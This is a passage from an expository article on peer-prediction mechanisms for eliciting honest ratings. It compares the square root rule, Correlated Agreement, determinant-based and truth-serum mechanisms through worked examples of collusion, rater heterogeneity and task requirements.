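*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many raters would have to collude before honesty stopped being their best choice. It studies the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues for a single task with two possible signals. Colluding raters agree on their strategies in advance but can't tell one another what they have seen, as when workers have 30 seconds to label an image.

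In the paper's example, each of 100 raters sees "high" with probability two thirds. A rater who sees "high" thinks another rater has a 0.8 chance of seeing it too, and one who sees "low" thinks that chance is 0.6 for "low". The organiser scores forecasts with the Brier rule, a proper scoring rule based on squared errors. If a group always reports "high", its members score higher against one another but lower against the honest raters. By the paper's formula, such a group needs at least 28 members to gain on average, and no other collusive strategy lets a smaller group gain.

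The members might be more cautious and join only if they would do at least as well as they would by being honest, whichever signal they saw. A group then needs 45 members. With 40, they would average 0.68, against 0.63 for honesty, but a member who saw "low" would expect only 0.48 from reporting "high", against 0.52 from telling the truth.

The same method works for collusion on a single handyman under the square root rule, because reports on the other handymen set the rewards for agreement. Suppose Bob has 100 customers, and a group of them agrees to always report No. A colluding customer earns 2.81 if her peer is in the group. If her peer is honest, she earns 0.77 on average, because honest customers report No 27.5% of the time. Her average pay exceeds the honest 1.114 if at least 17 of the other 99 customers are in the group, so the group needs 18 members. Under peer prediction with the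 Brier rule, the formula of Han and colleagues gives a minimum group size of 12 for the same handyman when the group always reports Yes.

These thresholds are shares of a task's raters, so they offer little protection when a task has few raters. If Bob has no more than six customers, two friends can gain by agreeing to report No, even though they may not be each other's peers. If he has only two customers and they know each other, each is certain to be the other's peer. A platform can reduce this risk by collecting more reports on each task and choosing the peer at random after the reports are in.

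Coordinating on the identity number across the whole platform takes far more people. If the colluding customers are spread randomly among the handymen and everyone else is honest, slightly more than 21% of customers would have to collude for the colluders to earn more than they would if everyone were honest. On a platform with 100,000 customers, that means more than 21,000 people, most of whom have never met.

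## What happens when raters differ from one another

So far, raters have differed in how they report but not in how they form their signals. The proof that honesty is a best reply requires that a rater and her peer have the same vectors, so it does not apply to Ann if she judges lateness differently from everyone else.

In that case, the other customers' vectors, v(Yes) and v(No), still set the prices, but Ann's beliefs after a visit come from vectors of her own. Let a(y) be her vector for the signal y and P(y) the probability that she sees y. If the others are honest, her expected reward for reporting z after seeing y is

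K × [the dot product of a(y) and v(z)] / [P(y) × |v(z)|]

As before, |v(z)| cancels, so Ann's choice of report matters only through the cosine of the angle between her own vector and the crowd's vector for the answer she reports. She does best to report the answer that makes this angle smallest. If she is like everyone else, her vector for No is the same as the crowd's, so the angle is zero and no other answer can do better. If she is different, the angle is usually positive, and the crowd's vector for some other answer may make a smaller angle with hers.

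### One unusual customer

In the handyman example, a customer who saw No does best to report No if seeing it leaves her more than 60% sure that her handyman is Not Punctual. A typical customer is 91% sure. The table shows what happens to Ann with K = 1 if she is the only unusual customer and her handyman was late by her own standards.

| How Ann judges lateness | How sure she is that he is Not Punctual | Reward for No | Reward for Yes |
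|---|---|---|---|
| Like everyone else | 91% | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| Overlooks half of all late arrivals | 91% | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| Records the wrong answer 20% of the time | 68% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Counts half of all punctual arrivals as late | 59% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Leniency does not harm truthful reporting, because a lenient customer who does notice lateness has evidence as good as anyone's. Strictness can give a customer a reason to misreport. If Ann counts a handyman as late when he rings the bell one minute after nine, her No is weak evidence about him, and she knows the next customer will probably be more forgiving. Her vector for No is 29 degrees from the crowd's vector for No but only 27 degrees from its vector for Yes, so she reports Yes.

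But honesty remains Ann's best reply until she counts about 47% of punctual arrivals as late. If she instead misremembers appointment times, honesty remains best until she records the wrong answer about 32% of the time. Honesty would also be best if half of all customers were as strict as Ann, because the rewards would then reflect their standards too. She would expect 1.00 from an honest No and 0.90 from Yes.

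Kamble and colleagues report empirical evidence that the rule's incentives are robust to mild subjectivity or observational biases. This is expected when honesty is a strict equilibrium, because a small change in one rater's beliefs can't reverse a clear preference for honesty. What counts as mild depends on the question. When two answers carry nearly the same information, the preference for honesty is weak, and a slight difference between raters may be enough to reverse it.

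The lecture slides *Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Crowdsourcing Platforms* take a harsher view, stating that the rule fails when workers follow the Dawid-Skene model, a standard statistical model in which each worker has her own error rates. This is right if "fails" means that the rule no longer guarantees honesty for every such group of workers, but the customer who is wrong 20% of the time also has her own error rate, and she is honest. The slides also note a practical difficulty: most algorithms that combine workers' answers efficiently are designed for the Dawid-Skene model, because a simple majority vote is already the most accurate method when workers are identical. A platform that needs such an algorithm therefore probably has workers who don't fit the square root rule's assumption.

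The calculations above also assume that Ann knows she is unusual. If customers differ but each believes she is a random member of the crowd, her beliefs about her peer come from the crowd's average vectors. Those vectors also set the rewards, so the original proof still applies to her. If Ann trusts an unreliable clock in her hall, for example, her honest reports are less accurate but her incentives don't change.

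### Films that divide the audience

Kamble and colleagues use an example about films to show that larger differences between raters can make any payment rule fail. Each film is either an action film or a drama, and raters say whether it was good or bad. Bob loves action films and Alice loves dramas.

Suppose, for illustration, that action films and dramas are equally common. Action-lovers like 90% of action films and 10% of dramas, drama-lovers do the reverse, and 60% of raters are action-lovers. Nobody knows a film's kind before watching it, and raters judge it only by whether they enjoyed it.

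| Rater | Chance that it is an action film | Chance that a random peer says Good |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who liked it | 0.90 | 0.564 |
| Alice, who disliked it | 0.90 | 0.564 |
| Bob, who disliked it | 0.10 | 0.436 |
| Alice, who liked it | 0.10 | 0.436 |

After watching a film that Bob liked and Alice disliked, they have the same beliefs about what everyone else will report. If a rule rewards them based on how their reports compare with other people's, a given report has the same expected reward for Bob as for Alice. A rule that makes reporting Good strictly better for Bob therefore makes it strictly better for Alice too, although her honest answer is Bad.

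Even with more tasks, no rule that treats Alice and Bob alike can make honesty strictly better for each of them than imitating the other. If Alice reports the opposite of her opinion on every film she sees, her reports have the same statistics as honest reports from Bob. Honesty is therefore strictly better for her only if an honest Alice earns more than an honest Bob. Bob can imitate Alice in the same way, so honesty is strictly better for him only if an honest Bob earns more than an honest Alice.

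Under the square root rule, if everyone reported honestly, the rewards for agreeing on either answer would be equal here. Alice would expect 0.86 from an honest answer and 1.11 from a false one, so the drama-lovers would start to lie. If they all reported the opposite of their opinions, everyone would in effect be reporting whether the film was an action film. This is a strict equilibrium and pays 1.28 on average, compared with 1.01 when everyone is honest. The platform would then publish a list of action films as its list of good films.

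Kamble and colleagues use the example to explain the intuition behind an impossibility result in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, a 2015 paper by Radanovic and Faltings. As Kamble and colleagues describe the result, it can be impossible to design a rule that strictly rewards honesty without knowing the generating model, unless one makes further assumptions about how raters' judgements are related.

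### Which questions fit

Questions about facts that the rater experienced usually fit the assumption. Kamble and colleagues give as examples how long a customer waited for a table (under 15 minutes, 15 to 30, or more), whether the handyman came on time, and whether a product matched the seller's description. A restaurant has some distribution of waiting times, and each customer's wait is a draw from it, whatever her tastes. The fit may still be imperfect. For example, a diner who eats out only on Saturday nights waits a long time everywhere, and if she knows that other people go on Tuesdays, she is in the same position as the strict customer.

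The assumption does not fit questions like "Did you like this film?" or peer grading in courses where it is hard to write clear grading criteria. Kamble and colleagues do consider it reasonable for some questions of taste, such as whether people prefer cats or dogs, or which colour they would like for the walls of their local Starbucks. Each customer's favourite colour is a draw from the tastes of her neighbourhood, so a customer who prefers green has learned something about her neighbours. The film question is different because Alice already knows she has a lasting trait that changes what her answer implies about other people's answers.

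One remedy is to ask about the trait first. The platform could ask raters which kind of film they prefer and compare action-lovers only with other action-lovers, or ask students which subjects they feel comfortable grading. In the example, honest raters in both groups would then earn 1.28 on average. Alice could still claim to be an action-lover and reverse all her answers, but she would earn the same 1.28, so she would gain nothing by lying.

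Kamble and colleagues also assume that one person's answers on separate tasks are independent, which rules out a rater whose bad mood affects all her evaluations that day. This assumption can fail even for factual questions.

### A repair for questions with two answers

If raters differ in how strict they are but rank the task types in the same order, a platform with a two-answer question can still make honesty an equilibrium. Kamble and colleagues call this condition *regularity*. It requires a single ranking of the task types such that every rater is more likely, by at least some fixed margin, to see the first answer on a higher-ranked type than on a lower-ranked one. Strict and lenient customers satisfy it because both are more likely to see Yes with a Punctual handyman. Bob and Alice violate it because he ranks action films above dramas and she ranks them the other way round.

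In peer grading, regularity means that every student is more likely to think an essay deserves an A if it does than if it doesn't. This is much weaker than requiring that students usually recognise an A essay. Kamble and colleagues compare it with asking people for the capital of Illinois. Many answer Chicago, so the correct answer, Springfield, may not get a majority. But regularity only requires that more people say Springfield than would if the capital were Chicago, which is presumably true.

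Graders may also care about different things, such as presentation or elegance. One grader may rank a neat but clumsy answer above a messy but elegant one while another does the opposite, which violates regularity. Kamble and colleagues reply that graders typically evaluate each feature separately, and that regularity is a reasonable condition for each feature on its own.

When regularity holds, the platform can use the inverse-frequency rule. With two answers, it works for the following reasons:

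1. When Ann sees Yes, the higher-ranked types become more probable in her mind and the lower-ranked ones less probable.
2. Her peer, whoever it is, is more likely to say Yes on the types that gained probability than on those that lost it.
3. Ann's probability that her peer will say Yes therefore rises above the overall share of Yes reports, and her probability of No falls below the overall share of No.
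4. The price of each answer is K divided by its share, so she expects more than K from the truth and less than K from a lie.

The same argument applies in reverse when Ann sees No. It doesn't depend on her vector matching her peer's, so it holds even though they differ.

Suppose half of all essays deserve an A and the rest deserve a B. Half the students are lenient graders, who see an A in 95% of A essays and 60% of B essays. The others are harsh and see an A in 40% of A essays and 10% of B essays. If everyone is honest, 51% of all reports are A, and with K = 1 the expected rewards are as follows.

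| Grader and impression | Chance that a peer says A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, saw A | 0.55 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Lenient, saw B | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Harsh, saw A | 0.61 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Harsh, saw B | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

All four do best by being honest, even though harsh graders get most A essays wrong. The square root rule would also work with these graders, but it isn't guaranteed to. It failed in the example of the strict customer and the handymen. Under the inverse-frequency rule, she would get 1.14 for an honest No and 0.95 for a Yes.

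To estimate the shares, the platform takes one report per task, each from a different rater, so that a harsh student who grades a hundred essays counts only once. Kamble and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium if there are enough tasks and each rater does only a limited number of them. The number of tasks needed depends on K, the margin in the regularity condition and how rare the rarest task type can be. They also describe a variant that needs only two tasks, in which a rater earns K if she agrees with another rater of the same task, and another K if she disagrees with a rater of a different task.

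This repair lacks some of the square root rule's guarantees. When raters differ, Kamble and colleagues show only that honesty under the inverse-frequency rule pays more than answering at random, which always pays K. They do not show that honesty pays more than every other shared strategy. With more than two possible answers, the rule needs the self-predicting condition. They find it unclear whether any reasonable assumption about raters implies this condition, even when the raters are identical. The earlier example of handymen who could come early, late or on time shows how the condition can fail.

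### Signals finer than the answers

Even identical raters may have different evidence for the same answer. For example, No may be the truthful answer both for a customer who waited five minutes and for one who waited two hours. The first has much weaker evidence about the handyman and, like the strict customer, may do better by reporting Yes.

The essay graders in Frongillo and colleagues' paper, who form a numerical impression but can report only "high" or "low", face the same problem. Under output agreement, the teacher's threshold drifts until everyone gives the same report. Frongillo and colleagues also examine several rules that do better when there are only two signals. One, by Dasgupta and Ghosh, subtracts a penalty based on how common the reports are on other tasks. Under some conditions, the threshold then settles at a finite value and "everyone says low" becomes unstable. But in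 many cases there is only one such value, and the teacher can't choose it because it depends on how impressions are distributed. Frongillo and colleagues find much the same for the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks raters to predict others' reports, and for a rule called Determinant Mutual Information. A rule called Correlated Agreement has similar limits when there are more than two possible reports. They don't analyse the square root rule.

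We can work out what the square root rule would do in their example, where an impression is the essay's quality plus personal noise, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With many essays and a teacher-set threshold of 0.1, a grader whose impression is exactly 0.1 thinks a peer will say "high" with probability 0.484. Agreement on "high" is rarer and so earns a larger reward. With K = 1, her expected reward is 0.875 for "high" and 0.858 for "low". Graders slightly below the threshold therefore also prefer "high", and the threshold moves down towards 0 instead of up.

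The threshold stops moving at 0, because the two answers are then equally common and a grader on the borderline is indifferent between them. The reports stay informative, which is a clear improvement on output agreement, but the teacher again can't choose the threshold. If she wanted "high" to mean an impression above 1, about 24% of impressions would qualify. But when the other graders used a threshold of 1, a grader would do best to use about 0.69. As the others followed, the threshold would keep falling until half of all reports were "high".

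Frongillo and colleagues propose letting graders give finer reports than the teacher needs, such as low, medium and high, and paying them by Correlated Agreement. The teacher then decides which of these reports count as high. In their example with normally distributed impressions, she can adjust the rule to make more thresholds stable than any of the two-answer rules allows.

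## How other mechanisms reach similar guarantees

The square root rule's guarantees depend on raters sharing a strategy and forming their signals in the same way. Other mechanisms relax one or both conditions, usually by requiring more work from each rater or more knowledge from the platform.

### Honesty can be an equilibrium without paying best

Having many tasks doesn't by itself make honesty the best-paid outcome. Kamble and colleagues show this with Miller and colleagues' peer-prediction method. Suppose the center doesn't know the probabilities it needs for its forecasts, so it estimates them from reports on a large number of tasks. It scores each forecast with the spherical rule, a proper scoring rule. If Ann reports y and her peer reports z, Ann earns

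m(z given y) / √(the sum over all answers x of m(x given y)²)

where m(z given y) is the estimated probability that a peer reports z when a rater reports y.

With enough tasks, honesty is a strict equilibrium as long as different signals lead to different forecasts. But if all raters always give the same answer, the center learns to forecast that answer with certainty, so everyone earns 1. In Kamble and colleagues' example, there are m equally common answers and one rater's signal doesn't help predict another's. The center then gives each answer a probability of 1/m, and honest raters earn 1/√m. With four answers, that is half of what they would earn if they all always gave the same answer.

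This example is extreme because the raters' signals are unrelated, but the same thing happens with the handymen. An honest customer expects to earn 0.82 after a punctual visit and 0.71 after a late one, or 0.79 on average, while customers who always report Yes earn 1.

The center could fix this by subtracting the score of a forecast that uses only the overall share of each answer, not Ann's report. Customers who always report Yes would then earn 1 − 1 = 0, and honest customers would earn 0.790 − 0.775 = 0.015. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove that every proper scoring rule yields a payment measure that is zero for unrelated reports and never increases when a rater distorts her signals. Most of the mechanisms below also pay only for agreement beyond what raters could reach without looking at the task.

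### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, introduced the first mechanism of this kind for questions with two answers. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Choose a task, b, that Ann and her peer have both rated. If their reports match, Ann earns 1.
2. Choose another task, p, that Ann has rated, and a third task, q, that her peer has rated. If Ann's report on p matches her peer's report on q, she loses 1.

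If A and B stand for the reports of Ann and her peer, her pay is

1[A(b) = B(b)] − 1[A(p) = B(q)]

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

This is the same comparison as in the teaching assistant's checks, with a peer in place of the assistant. Honest customers again match 70% of the time on the same task and 60% on different ones, so each earns 0.10 on average. Customers who always say Yes earn nothing.

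No other strategies do better. We can define a rater's sensitivity as the chance that she reports Yes after seeing Yes minus the chance that she reports Yes after seeing No. It is 1 for an honest rater, 0 for one who ignores her signal and −1 for one who swaps the answers. Ann's expected pay is 0.101 times her own sensitivity times her peer's, whether or not they use the same strategy. The product of the two sensitivities is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if both raters are honest or both swap. In the two-town example, customers in the south who always said Yes would earn nothing, while honest customers in the north would still earn 0.10.

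Dasgupta and Ghosh focused mainly on effort. In their model, a rater who makes no effort is right half the time, while one who tries is right more often, with a probability that may differ from rater to rater. They prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is the equilibrium with the highest pay for everyone, if rewards cover the cost of effort. For the student who valued the effort of reading an essay at 10 cents, each match would have to be worth about $1.

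Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that trusted raters can make effort and honesty essentially the only equilibrium, even if the platform doesn't know who the trusted raters are. If everyone always says Yes, Ann expects to earn nothing whatever she reports. But if there is even a small chance that her peer is a trusted rater who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, she expects to earn a little by being honest.

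According to their paper, honesty pays best even if raters can use a different strategy on each of their tasks. But this can't hold if raters coordinate on a particular task. If all of one handyman's customers agree to report No, they always match on him and lose only 0.60 on average in the second comparison, so each earns about 0.40 for rating him. Kamble and colleagues quote Dasgupta and Ghosh's informal version of the assumption that rules out such coordination: "workers treat the tasks equally".

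### Grades of truthfulness

Later papers distinguish several guarantees. Each usually assumes that a rater uses one strategy on all her tasks, though different raters may use different strategies.

- A mechanism is **strongly truthful** if honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than every other combination of strategies, except those in which raters relabel the answers, which may pay the same.
- A mechanism is **informed truthful** if no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which a rater ignores her signals pays strictly less. Some strategies that lose part of the information may pay as much as honesty.
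- A mechanism is **dominantly truthful** if honesty gives a rater the highest expected pay whatever strategies the others use, and strictly more than ignoring her signals if the others are honest.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is strongly truthful when raters' signals are positively related. It isn't dominantly truthful, because a rater whose peer swaps the answers does better by swapping them too.

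### More than two answers

With three answers, subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks can fail. Take the earlier example in which handymen can arrive on time, early or late, and only Keen ones ever arrive early. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe how signals are related using a table they call the Delta matrix. Its entry for answers i and j is

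Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

This is the probability that two raters of the same task see i and j, minus the same probability for raters of two different tasks.

| | Peer saw on time | Peer saw early | Peer saw late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann saw on time | 0.0100 | 0.0150 | −0.0250 |
| Ann saw early | 0.0150 | 0.0225 | −0.0375 |
| Ann saw late | −0.0250 | −0.0375 | 0.0625 |

If the platform rewards only exact matches, honest customers earn the sum of the diagonal, or 0.095. But a customer whose handyman came on time earns more by reporting "early", because this replaces 0.0100 with 0.0150. If all customers reported "early" for both kinds of arrival, they would earn 0.125.

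Shnayder and colleagues prove that the simple extension to several answers is strongly truthful if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. When raters are interchangeable, this condition is also necessary. They also report that the grades students gave one another on a large online course platform don't satisfy it.

Their own mechanism, Correlated Agreement, counts two different answers as agreeing if they are positively related. The score S(i, j) is 1 if Δ(i, j) is positive and 0 otherwise, and Ann's pay is

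S(A(b), B(b)) − S(A(p), B(q))

In the example, "on time" and "early" now count as agreement, and honest customers earn the sum of all the positive entries, or 0.125.

No other strategies can earn Ann more. Whatever strategies she and her peer use, her expected pay is the sum, over all pairs of signals i and j, of Δ(i, j) times the average score they get after seeing i and j. That score is between 0 and 1, so her expected pay can't exceed the sum of the positive entries in the table. A rater who ignores her signals has an expected pay of zero, because each row and column of the table adds up to zero.

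Correlated Agreement is therefore informed truthful, but it isn't strongly truthful here. A customer who reports every punctual arrival as "early" earns as much as an honest one, although the firm can no longer tell early arrivals from punctual ones. The square root rule discourages this, because average pay would fall from 1.139 to 1.119 with K = 1 if all customers did it. However, Shnayder and colleagues prove that no mechanism with a similar structure and similar information is strongly truthful for a larger family of signal distributions than Correlated Agreement.

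The platform needs to know which entries of the Delta matrix are positive, but not their sizes. With that knowledge, two raters and three tasks are enough. Each rater does at least two tasks and shares at least one with her peer, as *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) also specifies.

Otherwise, the platform can estimate the signs from the reports. Raters can't gain by distorting the estimates, because the argument above works for any scores between 0 and 1. But the guarantee becomes approximate, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. Kamble and colleagues point out that if the relationship between raters' signals differs from pair to pair, each pair has to do many tasks together.

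### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck developed a general framework that includes many of these mechanisms. Kong (2021) explains in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* that the platform pays Ann based on how informative her reports and her peer's reports are about each other. The measure of informativeness must be zero when the reports are unrelated, and it must not increase when somebody processes one rater's reports without looking at the other's.

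Ann's strategy only processes her signals, so distorting them can't increase her pay. This is true whatever her peer's strategy is, since the measure compares Ann's reports with whatever her peer submits. The mechanism is therefore dominantly truthful as long as honest reports have a positive measure.

The best-known such measure is Shannon's mutual information:

the sum over all answers y and z of P(y, z) × log[P(y, z) / (P(y) × P(z))]

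For two honest customers of the same handyman, it is 0.031 using natural logarithms. If Ann reports half of her No signals as Yes out of kindness, it falls to 0.012, and if she always reports Yes, it falls to zero. *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism and Correlated Agreement are special cases of the framework with a different measure.

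Shannon's measure is hard to use as a payment because the platform sees reports rather than probabilities. No payment calculated from a fixed number of reports has an expected value exactly equal to the measure for every distribution. The guarantee is exact only in the limit, as the number of tasks shared by the same two raters grows.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that avoids this problem. If a question has m answers, Ann and her peer both rate at least 2m tasks, and the platform splits these into two groups of at least m. For each group, it makes a table, M₁ or M₂, that counts how often Ann gave each answer while her peer gave each answer. Ann's pay is

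det M₁ × det M₂

where det stands for the determinant. For a question with two answers, the determinant is the number of tasks on which both said Yes times the number on which both said No, minus the number on which only Ann said Yes times the number on which only her peer did.

Suppose Ann and her peer have both rated four handymen, split into two groups of two. A group's determinant is 1 if they both say Yes about one handyman and No about the other. It is −1 if Ann says Yes and her peer says No about one handyman, and they give the reverse answers about the other. Otherwise it is 0. For honest customers the determinant averages 0.101, so their expected pay for all four handymen is 0.101², or 0.0103.

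A rater's strategy multiplies the expected determinant by a number between −1 and 1, which is the rater's sensitivity when there are two possible answers. Ann's strategy affects both groups, so her expected pay is 0.0103 times the square of her sensitivity times the square of her peer's. She therefore has the same reason to be honest whether her peer is honest, is kind or swaps all the answers.

The mechanism even works for the audience divided between action films and dramas. If Alice and her peer have seen the same four films, she expects to earn 0.10 by reporting honestly, whether her peer has similar or opposite tastes. She would earn just as much by reversing all her opinions, as she would under any rule that treats both groups alike.

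But the payments can be very uneven. Suppose essays follow the same probabilities as the handymen, and a student values the effort of reading each one at 10 cents, or 40 cents for four. One unit of score must be worth about $39 to make reading them worthwhile. About 2.3% of honest students would win $39, 1.3% would lose $39, and the rest would get nothing. Grading more essays would reduce the variation. For tasks with two possible answers, Aznag and colleagues replace the split into two groups with a formula that they show has the lowest variance for any fixed number of tasks.

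With three or more answers, the determinant of the true probability table is zero if there are fewer hidden types than answers. The handymen who come early, late or on time are of only two types, so every customer expects to earn nothing whatever she reports. The square root rule still makes honesty strictly better here.

Kong later constructed volume mutual information, a larger family of measures that also work with a finite number of tasks. In Kong's 2021 analysis of how to pay for effort, the best dominantly truthful scheme pays a fixed sum if the two raters' reports are informative enough and nothing otherwise. That scheme would need infinitely many tasks, but mechanisms in the new family can come arbitrarily close to it.

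### How the square root rule compares

Kong criticises Kamble and colleagues' mechanism for having "a weak truthfulness property", because honesty beats only equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy. Kong adds that the platform still needs many tasks in total.

When all raters use the same strategy and there are many tasks, the square root rule has the same property as a strongly truthful mechanism, since only relabelling earns as much as honesty. But if raters can use different strategies, the rule isn't even informed truthful, as in the two-town example. It also isn't dominantly truthful, since a customer surrounded by people who always say Yes earns nothing by reporting No.

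Kamble and colleagues reply that under their rule, each rater can do as few as one task. Correlated Agreement and the mutual-information framework require each rater to do many tasks if the platform has no prior knowledge. The determinant mechanism, which Kong published after the first versions of the square root rule, requires far fewer, but two raters must still do at least four of the same tasks. A teacher can easily give two students the same four essays to grade, but few pairs of homeowners have hired the same four handymen. When raters do have many tasks in common, Kamble and colleagues' paired design also removes the restriction to shared strategies.

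### The smallest possible number of tasks

Two papers from 2026 show how far the number of shared tasks can be reduced. They cover payments that depend on two raters' reports, average zero when the reports are unrelated, and never reward distortion, whatever the true probabilities are.

For questions with two answers, Aznag and colleagues prove that:

- with three or fewer shared tasks, expected pay must always be zero;
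- with four or five, it must be a multiple of the squared determinant;
- with six or more, other measures become possible.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extends the lower limit to any number of answers. If both raters choose from n answers, a mechanism whose expected pay isn't always zero needs at least 2n shared tasks, and 2n are enough. A rating from one to five stars needs ten. The bound applies both to dominantly truthful mechanisms and to those that only make honesty a best reply to an honest peer. Kong has published a computer-checked proof of the algebra behind the bound.

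If the raters choose from lists of different lengths, the one with the longer list must always have an expected pay of zero. With a fixed number of tasks, for example, a platform can't reward one person's star ratings by comparing them with another person's yes-or-no answers.

The same paper proves that when both lists have the same length, expected pay must be the squared determinant times some other factor. Any mechanism that meets these conditions with a fixed number of tasks must therefore also fail with three answers and two types of handymen.

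Other mechanisms need fewer tasks because they give up one of the conditions. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that signals are positively related, and Correlated Agreement can use prior knowledge of the signs of the correlations between signals. The square root rule uses reports from many other raters and does not need to pay zero for unrelated reports. Aznag and colleagues let the number of tasks vary at random. They describe a measure, based on a quadratic scoring rule, that works for any number of possible answers and takes fewer than three tasks on average, although a particular pair of raters may have to do many more.

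Kong gives up protection against some lies instead. One of the mechanisms in the 2026 paper needs only four tasks for any number of answers. If x₁ to x₄ are Ann's reports and y₁ to y₄ her peer's, both earn

1[x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂] − 2 × 1[x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₃] + 1[x₁ = x₂ and y₃ = y₄]

The expected value is the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix. Ann can't gain by relabelling the answers, ignoring her signals, or randomly mixing these two strategies. But she may gain by merging answers. In the three-answer handyman example, an honest pair earns 0.0090, while a customer who reports every punctual arrival as "early" to an honest peer earns 0.0119.

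### When raters see all their tasks first

The guarantees so far assume that a rater's report on one task doesn't depend on what she saw on the others. This is often unrealistic. A student who has already given three As may hesitate to give a fourth, and a conference reviewer may not want to reject every paper in the batch.

Zhang and Schoenebeck show that such strategies can defeat Correlated Agreement even when the peer is honest. They tried random probability tables with three possible answers and found cases in which a rater gains by choosing her reports on two tasks together. This happens because the mechanism scores one report against a task whose signal she has also seen.

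Their solution is to shuffle each rater's tasks and choose one that Ann and her peer both rated, j, and one that only her peer rated, d. Ann's pay becomes

S(A(j), B(j)) − S(A(j), B(d))

In the two-answer handyman example, she earns 1 if her report on the shared handyman matches her peer's report on the same handyman but not her peer's report on the other one, and loses 1 if the reverse is true. Only one of her reports counts, and she doesn't know which. She also can't learn anything about that task from her other signals, so planning her reports together can't help if her peer is honest.

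This makes honesty an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that honesty pays best when both raters plan their reports together. For that, Zhang and Schoenebeck propose the matching agreement mechanism. If Ann reports i on the shared task and her peer reports k on the shared task and l on the other, the platform calculates

Γ(i, k, l) = P(i, k) × P(l) − P(i, l) × P(k)

Here P(i, k) is the probability that Ann sees i and her peer sees k on the same task, and P(l) is the probability that her peer sees l. Ann earns 1 if Γ is positive, loses 1 if it is negative and gets nothing if it is zero. Γ is positive when her report fits her peer's report on the shared task better than her peer's report on the other task. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, even if raters choose all their reports together, and ignoring the signals always pays less. As with Correlated Agreement, the platform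 must know the signs of Γ or estimate them from many tasks.

*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines the same question for the determinant mechanism, which Zhang and Schoenebeck's conversion doesn't cover. If Ann's peer uses one strategy on every task, honesty remains a best reply, even if she can choose all her reports together. The reason is simple with two answers and groups of two tasks. If Ann sees the same answer on both tasks in a group, that group's expected determinant is zero whatever she reports. If she sees different answers, no other reports do better than honest ones.

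However, honest reporting no longer earns the most if both raters can plan their reports jointly. In Frongillo's example, two raters always see the same thing, and Yes and No are equally likely. Honest reports on four tasks earn them 1/4 on average. If they instead ignore their signals and report Yes, No, Yes, No, both determinants are 1 and they earn 1 every time. The mechanism is therefore not informed truthful for such strategies. It isn't dominantly truthful either, because an honest rater whose peer follows the pattern expects to earn nothing, while copying the pattern would earn her 1.

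The gap would be much larger for the handymen, since honest customers earn only 0.0103. A platform can make this particular pattern earn nothing on average by giving each rater the tasks in her own random order, as in Kong's 2021 description. But raters could still coordinate on a visible feature of the tasks. Zhang and Schoenebeck rule this out by assuming that raters can tell tasks apart only by the signals they receive.

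### Asking for predictions

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, takes a different approach. It works with a single task, but each rater gives her answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. A rater who answers k earns

log(x(k) / g(k)) + α × the sum over all answers z of x(z) × log(p(z) / x(z))

Here x(z) is the actual share of raters who answer z, p(z) is the share predicted by the rater being scored, and g(k) is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. The first part of the score rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part, weighted by a positive constant α, rewards accurate predictions.

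Suppose thousands of customers rate one handyman who is Not Punctual. If they are honest, half say No. Those who saw Yes predict that 21% will say No, and those who saw No predict 46%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is 31%. Because No is more common than predicted, it scores log(0.50/0.31), or 0.49, while Yes scores −0.27. If he were Punctual, No would score −1.45 and Yes 0.20. A customer who saw No is 91% sure that he is Not Punctual, so she expects 0.31 from reporting No and −0.23 from reporting Yes.

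Kamble and colleagues note that honesty gives the highest expected pay of any equilibrium under this mechanism. If everyone always says Yes and predicts that everyone else will, both parts of the score are zero. Honest customers earn 0.11 on average from their answers and lose α × 0.11 on their predictions, so if α is less than 1, they earn more than they would if everyone always said Yes. If α is 1, the scores add up to zero and customers can't gain as a group.

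The organiser doesn't need to know the probabilities, but the raters must hold the same beliefs about them, and the theory requires an unlimited number of raters for each task. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this impractical when the platform has to pay for every report. They point out that a later version for small groups gives the highest possible reward to raters who all blindly agree. Shnayder and colleagues expect platforms to prefer mechanisms that collect only answers, because asking for predictions is cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

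### The mechanisms side by side

In the last column of the table, each rater uses the same strategy on all her tasks unless the entry says otherwise, and relabelling the answers may earn a rater as much as reporting honestly.

| Mechanism | Answers allowed | Tasks per rater | Must raters be alike? | What honesty is proved to beat or equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root rule | Any number | One, with many tasks in total | Yes | Every strategy that all raters share, as the total number of tasks grows |
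| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two | At least two | No, but signals must be positively related | All combinations of strategies |
| Correlated Agreement, signs known | Any number | At least two | Assumed for simplicity; some differences are tolerable | All combinations, but merging answers may pay the same |
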